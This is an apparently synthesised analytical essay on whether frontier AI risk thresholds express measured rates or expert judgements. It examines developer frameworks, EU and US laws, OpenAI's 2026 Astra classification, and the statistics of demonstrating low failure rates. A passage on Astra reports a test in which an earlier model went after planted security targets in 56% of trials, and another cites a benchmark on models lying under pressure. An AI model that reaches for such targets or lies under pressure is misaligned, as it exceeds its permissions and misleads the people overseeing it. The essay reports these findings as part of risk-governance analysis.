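# Frontier AI risk thresholds as frequencies or as expert judgements

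## Thresholds, safety cases and the meanings of probability

Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, publish policies on when a model would be too dangerous to train or release without further safeguards. These policies set thresholds, and the company states whether each new model has reached any of them. The harms at issue are severe and rare, and some have never happened. A standard example is a terrorist group building a biological weapon with a model's help. Saying that a model is below a threshold therefore makes a claim, explicit or implied, about how likely such an event is. Philosophers and risk analysts have long disagreed about what claims of this kind mean. Their disagreement matters here because the meaning of a claim determines what could count as evidence for or against it.

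### From framework to decision

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy for all its frontier models. It sets out which dangers the developer tracks, where its thresholds lie and what the developer does when a model reaches one. Most thresholds in these frameworks are *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

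A *risk threshold* is a limit on the harm itself, expressed as a likelihood and a severity. Older industries have many of them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. It also cites British nuclear regulation, under which the risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

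Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that the danger from a given capability also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Estimating risk therefore requires a *risk model*, which sets out the steps that lead from a capability to harm, with a probability or rate for each. Developers still mostly rely on capability thresholds because they can test capabilities more easily than they can estimate risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, risk is hard to estimate because historical data is lacking, failures may be unprecedented and AI systems interact with society in complex ways. But safeguards become harder to justify when a threshold isn't directly tied to a concrete harm scenario, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

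The lack of history may not settle the matter. At the AI Action Summit, the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute brought together people from AI, aviation and nuclear power. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* reports that some participants objected that nuclear power was also a new industry when discussion of its thresholds began. Participants also warned that a precise number can hide the value judgement behind it. That judgement is about how safe is safe enough, which no theory of probability can determine.

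A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketches an example. The scope is a model that anyone with a free account can use over the internet. The objective is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, defined as a probability of at least 1 in 10 million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause serious harm. The evidence includes test results, reports from outside specialists who attacked the system, and a record of how experts chose the capability limits.

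A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. The case has to explain why a model below the developer's framework thresholds is safe enough to deploy, and showing that the developer followed its own framework is not enough. A reviewer will look for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim in the case might be false or the evidence might not support it. One example is that the testers spent too little effort drawing out the model's abilities and so underestimated them.

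In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, using tests and arguments to show which side of the framework's threshold the model falls on. An internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator acts on it. The objective in Buhl and colleagues' example includes a number, but "a probability of 1 in 10 million per year" could mean at least two quite different things.

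### Frequency and degree of belief

The most important distinction here, between frequency and probability, comes from nuclear risk analysis. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) thought that the two main schools of probability were both right but used one word for different ideas. They proposed calling one idea frequency and keeping the word probability for the other.

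A *frequency* is the number of times something happens in a repeated experiment, divided by the number of times it could have happened. It can in principle be measured, even if nobody has yet run the experiment. Counting requires a *reference class*, the set of cases to be counted, and there is often more than one to choose from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates this with one man's chance of living to 80. He is a male, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor. Men in each of these classes reach 80 at different rates, and frequencies alone do not determine which rate is his.

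Single events are another problem for defining probability as frequency. If someone tosses a coin only once, the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, even if the coin is fair. Some frequentists reply that the probability is the proportion of heads there would be if the tossing went on forever. That repairs the definition, but nobody observes the infinite series, and any finite run of tosses is compatible with any limiting proportion.

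The other idea is *degree of belief*, in which a probability measures how confident someone is, or ought to be, given what they know. Kaplan and Garrick gave the numbers a fixed meaning using a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. They define a probability of 0.632 as the confidence one has that a blind draw will give a coupon numbered 632 or less. The same number can then express equal confidence about a horse race or any other event that happens once.

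Bayesians disagree about how tightly evidence constrains a person's degrees of belief. The minimum requirement is coherence, which means obeying the rules of probability. Someone who breaks these rules and bets accordingly can end up accepting a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Subjective Bayesians require little more than coherence, while objective Bayesians hold that the evidence largely determines how confident a rational person should be. Kaplan and Garrick took a strong form of the objective view from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, which holds that two reasoners with the same total information must assign the same probability. If that is right, a critic can challenge a degree of belief, unlike a mere opinion, by arguing that it does not follow from the evidence.

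Frequencies can also be used to check degrees of belief. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 100 events and about ten of them happen, she is well calibrated at that level. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them.

### Variability and lack of knowledge

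An outcome can be hard to predict because of *variability*, a real difference between cases, or because of *lack of knowledge*. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate variability with turbine trips, or unplanned shutdowns, at power plants. Some plants have more trips than others, and they still would if the analysts knew everything about every plant. An analyst may also lack knowledge of how often the turbine at one particular plant trips. Each year of operating records makes her less unsure, though the turbine itself has not changed. Risk analysts often call these two kinds of uncertainty aleatory and epistemic, respectively, but usage varies. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) treats uncertainty analysis as identifying limits in scientific knowledge.

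A developer testing a model faces both variability and a lack of knowledge. The model may give a usable answer on one attempt and a useless one on the next, and a trained biologist may get more out of it than a novice. A large enough set of trials would measure this variability. But the testers may not know whether the laboratory task resembles what a real attacker would have to do, and they cannot find out by repeating the same task.

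Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, distinguished three formats for stating likelihood. He used frequency for situations that repeat and probability for one-off events, such as a mission to Mars. He used "probability of frequency" for cases where a rate exists, at least as a thought experiment, but nobody has measured it, so the analyst states how confident they are in each of its possible values. Statements about AI thresholds can take any of these forms.

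### One sentence, read three ways

Suppose a developer writes in a report on a new model, "the chance that this model enables a mass-casualty attack within a year is below 1 in 10,000." This invented sentence is more explicit than most real ones.

On the frequency reading, the developer is claiming a rate that a repeatable process could estimate. For example, the claim could be that an attack the model made possible occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the years when a model of this ability is in public use with these safeguards. The claim is true if the rate is that low, whatever anybody believes. But the developer has to say which class of cases the rate covers, because years of use, models of similar ability and attempts by would-be attackers give different rates.

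Counts of attacks can support a frequency claim, but it is more realistic to count successes in trials of the separate steps and combine them in a risk model. A small number of trials cannot show exactly how low a very low rate is. Kaplan notes that if 100 mice receive a low dose of a toxin and none falls ill, the experimenter can rule out a high rate of illness but cannot tell which very low rate is the true one.

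A count of attacks that is too high would show that the claim is wrong. A single year without an attack would be almost no evidence either way, because such a year has a probability of 99.99% if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and 99% if the true rate is a hundred times higher. An attack in that year would be a hundred times more probable at the higher rate, so it would be strong evidence against the developer's claim. It would not be proof, because events with a probability of 1 in 10,000 do occasionally happen.

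On the **judgement reading**, the sentence records what named people concluded from stated evidence. They are less confident that there will be an attack than that they would draw one particular coupon from a basket of 10,000. The sentence is true as a record if those people did reach that conclusion from that evidence. Whether the conclusion is good depends on how well the evidence supports it.

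Support for the judgement can include test results, what is known about the groups that might attempt an attack, the reasoning that connects the two, and the past calibration of the people who made the judgement. A critic can show that the judgement is unsound by finding a defeater, evidence that the assessors left out, or an incoherence in their estimates. For example, assessors who put the chance of a *biological* mass-casualty attack through this model at 1 in 5,000 cannot coherently put the chance of any mass-casualty attack through it below 1 in 10,000.

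An attack would be a reason to examine the assessors' work closely, but it would not by itself prove that they had reasoned badly. Kaplan and Garrick describe a Los Angeles man who did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked whether it was risky to reach inside, he would have said no. That answer was sensible given what he knew, but anyone who knew about the snake could have given a much better one.

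**The mixed reading.** On this view there is a rate, nobody knows it, and the sentence expresses a judgement about where it lies. The full statement would be a curve, p(φ), which spreads the assessors' confidence over the possible rates φ. The developer's sentence compresses that curve into one number, and there is more than one way to do so. It might mean that the assessors are, say, 90% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Or it might mean that their overall probability of an attack in the coming year is below 1 in 10,000. Kaplan and Garrick obtain that overall figure by averaging the rates, each weighted by the confidence placed in it:

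P = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ

Assessors can be confident that the rate is below the threshold even when their average estimate is above it. Suppose they are 90% confident that the rate is 1 in 100,000 and give the remaining 10% to the possibility that they have badly misunderstood the danger and the rate is 1 in 500. They are then 90% confident that the rate is below the threshold, but their average is about 1 in 4,800, which is above it. Almost all of that average comes from the possibility they think unlikely.

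So the mixed reading has two parts that can be right or wrong: whether the unknown rate is below 1 in 10,000, and whether the curve reflects the evidence. Assessors use trial counts to revise the curve through Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Expert judgement supplies the starting point and covers the steps that no one has tested. Data that point to a rate far outside the curve would count against the assessors, as would an argument that the curve is much too narrow given what they knew.

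### What would strengthen the claim, and who may challenge it

If the developer means a frequency, it can strengthen the claim by testing more, or by testing on cases that better match the reference class. Anyone with access to the model and the test procedure can challenge the result by repeating the tests, without having to persuade anybody that their judgement is better than the developer's.

If the developer means the probability as a judgement, further runs of the same test may add very little, because the doubt is often about how the test relates to a real attack. A better argument, an answer to a known defeater, or assessors with a better record of calibration would help more. Outsiders who can see only the final number, and not the evidence and reasoning behind it, can disagree but will find it hard to show where the mistake is. The developer's choice of what to publish therefore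 affects who can challenge the judgement.

On the mixed reading, if the curve is wide because there were too few trials, more trials will narrow it. If it is wide because the risk model relies on an untested assumption, someone has to test the assumption or argue about it. A statistician might challenge the counts while a specialist in biological weapons challenges the assumption, and both objections could be sound.

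*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that risk thresholds should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has reached them. This is reasonable on any of the readings of probability, but the reason to expect agreement differs. Evaluators of a frequency should agree because repeated measurements give similar results. If Jaynes was right, evaluators of a judgement should agree because they have the same evidence. If he was wrong, two careful people may consider all of that evidence and still disagree.

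The risk analyst Terje Aven (2019), in *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, says that nobody can communicate risk meaningfully without an interpretation of probability. For example, a board member signing a release decision may read "below 1 in 10,000" as a measured rate, think that the remaining doubt is statistical, and ask for a larger sample. If the staff who wrote the figure meant it as their own considered confidence, she would do better to ask what they assumed and who disagreed.

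## What developers' frameworks and the law say

Developers' published policies seldom express the likelihood of harm as a number, such as "below 1 in 10,000". They mostly describe thresholds in words such as "meaningful", "significant" and "severe". The numbers they do include usually specify how large a harm must be to count, or how a model performed on a test.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

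OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level presents "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector", and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even while developing it. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but this definition doesn't specify how likely the harm must be.

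OpenAI classes a model as High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance is compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. Researchers could test this in a trial by giving the model to some novices and only the older tools to others, then comparing their success rates. But OpenAI does not state how large the difference must be to count as meaningful. It describes the associated risk as a significantly increased "likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state actors, without giving a starting rate or a size of increase, so nobody could show that a model had crossed the threshold by counting attacks.

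The self-improvement category comes closest to a measurement. A model can reach Critical by producing a generational improvement (OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3) in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Anyone with the release dates could calculate the speed-up, although someone would still have to judge which advances are equivalent. The result would measure the speed of research, not the probability of harm.

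OpenAI uses both test scores and human judgement to decide whether a model has reached a capability level. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", which are scores fixed in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. Specialists can follow up with slower studies, such as laboratory work or attempts by experts to misuse the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. According to the framework, the finding that a model has reached a threshold "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This wording closely matches the judgement reading.

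OpenAI also wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall", both of which are frequencies. Precision is the share of models flagged by a test that have crossed the threshold, and recall is the share of models over the threshold that the test flags. To calculate either, OpenAI would need models whose true status someone had established by other means. In April 2025 it had no model at the Critical level in any category, so it could not measure recall for that level.

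The standard for safeguards is looser still. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release once it is confident that they do. OpenAI puts no number on the risk that may remain or on the confidence required. It may also relax this standard if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

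### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's thresholds resemble its competitors', partly because the companies borrow from one another. In footnotes to its framework, OpenAI credits Meta's framework as an influence on its criteria for choosing which capabilities to track, and notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a weapons threshold much like OpenAI's High level. A model reached it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. One of the policy's thresholds for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Both thresholds described what a model can do and didn't include a probability. Anthropic has since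 rewritten the policy.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, a model reached the first level for weapons if its help to actors with low to medium resources would result in additional expected harm on a severe scale. In risk analysis, "expected harm" standardly means the sum of each possible amount of harm multiplied by its probability. Read literally, the phrase requires an assessor to estimate how probable attacks of various sizes are with and without the model. Nobody has measured those rates, so the assessor would have to judge them, as on the mixed reading. The level included no figure for the probability or the harm.

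Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 started from catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the scenarios that could produce them. It counted a model as critical if the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out at least one such scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. To judge whether a model "uniquely" enables a scenario, an assessor has to consider what attackers could achieve with every other tool available to them, which tests of Meta's model alone could not establish.

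xAI took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, which set limits as rates on named tests. Its models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for dangerous help that a model should refuse. On MASK, a benchmark for whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt pushes it to lie, the rate of dishonest answers had to be below 1 in 2.

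xAI's limits are frequency claims. Anyone with the model and the same questions can count the answers, and a count above the limit shows that the model has failed. But the reference class is a set of test questions. A rate of 1 in 20 on those questions does not give the chance that a determined attacker will get what he needs, because he can rephrase a refused request as often as he likes. It also does not show how much a successful answer would help him. A risk model would have to connect these limits on a safeguard's performance to any harm.

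### What "cannot rule out" asserts

OpenAI had to apply its Critical level for the first time in the summer of 2026. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches the level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

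On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in an upcoming model, Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before from expert assessments and several days of internal tests, and it gave no probability.

The sentence does not imply one either. Let q be the probability, given the evidence, that Astra meets the definition of Critical. To rule this out, OpenAI would need q to be below some small cut-off, ε. "Cannot rule out" then means only that

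q ≥ ε

and OpenAI has not published a value for ε. If the cut-off were 1%, q could be anything from 1% to 100%. An engineer who thought it 5% likely that Astra was Critical and a colleague who thought it 90% likely could both put their names to the announcement. Even an exact value of q would only be the probability that the model has a certain ability, not the chance that somebody uses it to cause severe harm.

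The phrase does settle the burden of proof, or which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. A safety case starts from the same default. Under the opposite rule, a developer would treat a model as below the threshold until someone showed that it was above. Two companies with the same test results and the same q could therefore do opposite things if they followed opposite rules. So the phrase both describes OpenAI's evidence and invokes a policy for acting on it.

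The rule suits the available tests. OpenAI notes that some evaluations can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. For example, a model that cannot write an exploit even for a flaw the testers have described to it is unlikely to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Success at the easier task would not show that it can do the harder one. Failure is not conclusive either, because OpenAI treats any single measurement of capability as a lower bound. Outsiders may later get more out of the model with better tools or prompting. Somebody therefore has to judge how far below the threshold a score must be before the company can conclude that the model has not reached it.

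A good argument for a rule of this kind is that OpenAI can act without first settling how likely Critical is, if it would take the same precautions at a 5% chance as at a 90% chance. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

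The drawback is that outsiders learn little from the phrase "cannot rule out". A developer may be unable to rule out a capability because the model did alarmingly well, or because the tests were too weak to exclude anything. OpenAI did give its reason in Astra's case, which was strong performance in preliminary evaluations, but the phrase would have been equally true if the tests had been too weak. It also provides no way to rank two models when it applies to both.

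Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reported that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. For some weeks, OpenAI's own wording neither classified the model as Critical nor ruled it out. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company had "determined that Astra models may have a critical level of cyber capability". Determining that something *may* be so is odd as a finding of fact but makes sense as a decision about which precautions apply.

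### From "cannot rule out" to "we now believe"

OpenAI announced the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), writing, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". OpenAI was asserting that the model has the ability, and it gave some of its evidence.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it built a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating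 system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

This evidence is strong but does not exactly match the definition, which requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems. The published examples come from browser software and an operating system. Experts must judge whether these are enough to infer the same ability across many systems, and OpenAI presents its conclusion as a judgement of this kind, based on its investigation taken "all together". A critic could argue that browsers are unrepresentative of critical systems. Repeating ExploitBench would not help the critic, because the model already has a perfect score on it.

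The same announcement contains several actual frequencies, all concerning the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that these last figures describe behaviour in test conditions without cyber safeguards. The announcement does not give the number of tests, so a reader cannot tell how close to zero Astra's underlying rate is likely to be.

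These rates measure parts of the system, and OpenAI did not combine them into an estimate of risk. Its conclusion about the whole system was a judgement: "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It published no calculation linking the rates to that judgement.

There is also no published standard for checking that judgement. In the April 2025 text, OpenAI committed to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. After the first alarm over Astra, in August 2026, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described a rewrite already in progress.

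The latest published version still appears to be the one from April 2025. OpenAI has since issued related documents, including *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which mentions a framework still in preparation. It has also classified a second model as Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported on 5 November that the company had released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI may well have good reasons for thinking the safeguards on both models are adequate. Outsiders can examine the reasons it gives, but they cannot check them against a Critical standard that it set beforehand.

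### Few developers define the risk they will accept

OpenAI is not unusual in this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

One group of criteria concerns *risk tolerance*, the maximum risk a company will accept. Stelling and colleagues want companies to express it as a probability and a severity of harm, which makes it a risk threshold. Every company scored below 25% on this. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions, quantitative or qualitative, to define them.

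The assessors give two reasons for companies to state their risk tolerance. A company that does not state how much risk it accepts still accepts some through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders have difficulty examining that choice. A stated tolerance also makes it visible when a company weakens its standards. Both reasons hold whether the number is a measured rate or a considered judgement, since even a judgement can be compared with next year's once it is published as a figure.

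They also call for a chain from the tolerance down to things a company can measure. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable stand-in for the level of risk, such as a score on a test of dangerous ability. A *key control indicator* is a measurable stand-in for how well a safeguard works, such as a refusal rate. The company pairs the two, so that when a model reaches a given risk score, the safeguard must reach a given control score. A risk model justifies the pairing by showing that the remaining risk stays below the tolerance. By this standard, xAI's 1 in 20 and OpenAI's refusal rates for Astra look like control indicators without the rest of the chain.

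Stelling and colleagues grant that such low marks may be natural in so young a field. They also calculate that a company adopting the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54% overall but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas they examined. One possible explanation they suggest is that companies can copy governance from other industries, while methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI are still being developed.

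The assessors acknowledge that their scoring involves subjective judgement and that it records whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company could presumably gain marks by publishing a probability that it had no sound way of estimating. The low scores are therefore good evidence that companies have not said what risk they accept, but weaker evidence that they could have given a meaningful number.

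### What the EU, California and New York require

Laws now give developers' frameworks a formal role. The EU's AI Act places legal obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and these companies can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for both the EU and California rules.

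The safety and security chapter of the EU Code, published in July 2025, covers estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it in separate measures. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, but they may do so in numbers, words or a mixture. A score such as "moderate" can be enough, as can a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact". To decide whether a risk is acceptable, signatories must define measurable tiers and justify how they use them, with a suitable safety margin. The tiers must be based at least on what a model can do, and may also include estimates of risk. A signatory can therefore comply without giving any number for likelihood, and the Code sets no maximum probability of its own.

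OpenAI's document is an example of how a company can work within those terms. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from loss of control over a model, and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It then defines its tiers in words, and its definition of the top tier for cyberattacks is almost identical to the Critical definition. In describing how it accepts risk, it refers to "acceptable levels" and "appropriate safety margins" but gives no figures for either. It does commit to recording why a model's risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". On the judgement reading, this commitment is valuable because the company would be writing down in advance what could undermine its own argument.

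California's SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for harm. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with weapons of mass destruction and a model's evasion of human control. The law gives no other standard for likelihood. Developers must describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. These thresholds may be numerical, but the law does not require a probability.

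California law also sets a much lower threshold for harm than OpenAI does. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under the law but would not meet that definition. If OpenAI ever published a probability of harm, the same figure would be a much stronger claim of safety under the legal definition, because it would have to cover many smaller and presumably more likely events.

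New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar structure. It defined a *critical harm* as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, and barred developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. The governor signed the Act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. "Unreasonable" describes how much risk is too much, as "material" does in California's law. Neither word specifies a rate, although a court or regulator could hear evidence about rates when applying them.

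The wording of a threshold may matter most for enforcement. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer in California can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. If a company has promised that its model will answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, an investigator can check by counting the answers. To enforce a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the investigator has to show that the company's judgement was unsound or that the company never made one. A company concerned about its legal exposure therefore has some reason to avoid numbers, even where it could supply them.

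| Phrase | Source | Reading it fits best | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | OpenAI, High level for biology | Judgement, which measured success rates can inform | How much help is meaningful |
| "Cannot rule out" | OpenAI, 7 August 2026 | Judgement, joined to a burden of proof | How unlikely Critical must be before OpenAI can rule it out |
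| "Sufficiently minimize" the risk | OpenAI, standard for safeguards | Judgement | How much risk may remain |
| Additional expected harm on a severe scale | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Mixed | The probabilities and the amount of harm |
| Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered | xAI, August 2025 | Frequency | How test answers relate to real harm |
| Estimated probability and severity of harm | EU Code of Practice | Any of the three | The acceptable level |
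| "Foreseeable and material risk" | California's SB 53 | Judgement | The likelihood at which a risk becomes material |
| "Unreasonable risk" of critical harm | New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Judgement | The likelihood at which a risk becomes unreasonable |

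## Reading thresholds as rates from repeatable tests

Outsiders can check a published rate, such as xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted queries, by repeating the test. If their result differs from the developer's by more than chance would explain, somebody has made a mistake, and both sides know where to look for it. A rate also has error bars, whose width depends on how many trials the developer ran, not on how confident the developer is.

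The best reason to want rates is probably that they leave less room for wishful thinking. A company that has spent a great deal on a model would like to find that it is safe to sell, but this wish is less able to influence the verdict if the company fixed the test, the scoring rule and the pass mark before seeing any results. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT in 20 different ways, and they froze the forecasts before looking at the figures from real use. They had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat a naive guess that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The team reported that overall the forecasts did not beat it, whereas people asked for their general impression of the method might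 well have called it a success.

Engineers argued for such numbers long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, start from the premise that it is unreasonable to exempt software from numerical reliability requirements where engineers treat other risks numerically. The software's developers must then demonstrate rigorously that it meets those requirements. For language models, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, want safety evaluations to relate the severity of a behaviour to its probability over a defined range of prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) argues that estimating the rates of rare harmful outputs is feasible, and that it is critical because models receive billions of queries a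 day, so even very unlikely outputs will occur.

### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials, each with the same unknown probability p of failure, and sees no failures at all. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

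The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. A hundred clean trials therefore give an upper limit of about 3%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than 1 in 20 series of 100 trials would come out clean. The probability that the rate is below 3% also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

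To show that a rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs 29,956 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000. A developer could easily run that many automated tests, but the result may not be very useful. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a model that people use a billion times still fails 100,000 times, which may be tolerable if the failure is a rude answer but would be disastrous if it were a usable recipe for a pathogen.

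For such failures, a developer would want to expect fewer than one in the whole deployment. With N uses, the failure rate must then be below 1/N, and by the same formula the test needs about 3N trials without a failure. The pre-deployment test would therefore have to be about three times as large as the deployment itself. Limits on catastrophes per year are even harder to test. Buhl and colleagues' safety case gives an example objective of a probability below 1 in 10 million per year, which would take about 30 million catastrophe-free years to demonstrate directly.

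### The precedent from aviation software

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, described this difficulty in the aircraft industry in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example is a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or an average of at least 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running ten copies at once would wait an average of at least a billion hours, about 114,000 years, to see one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

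Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by another route. They imagined an observer with no prior view of a program who watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it then survives a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so the observer should give even odds that it will run for as long again. A thousand clean hours justify an even bet on another thousand. To justify an even bet on a billion hours, the program has to have run for a billion already. The observer can do better only by starting with strong beliefs from some other source.

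Fixing bugs as testing finds them does not help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated to the required reliability from an experiment in which programs failed less often as programmers removed bugs. The programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs from one program, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause failures most often tend to show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

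Another shortcut is to test the parts of a system separately and multiply their failure rates, but this works only if the parts fail independently. Suppose a dangerous request has to get past two safeguards, each of which misses fewer than 1 in 100. If they failed independently, fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests would get past both, and testers could support this with about 300 trials of each safeguard without a miss, instead of 30,000 of the pair. But Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, and combining the versions improved reliability much less than independence would imply. Some inputs are hard for every team's program to handle, and a request that gets past one AI safeguard may well get past the other for the same reason. Testers have to test the safeguards together to find out how often this happens.
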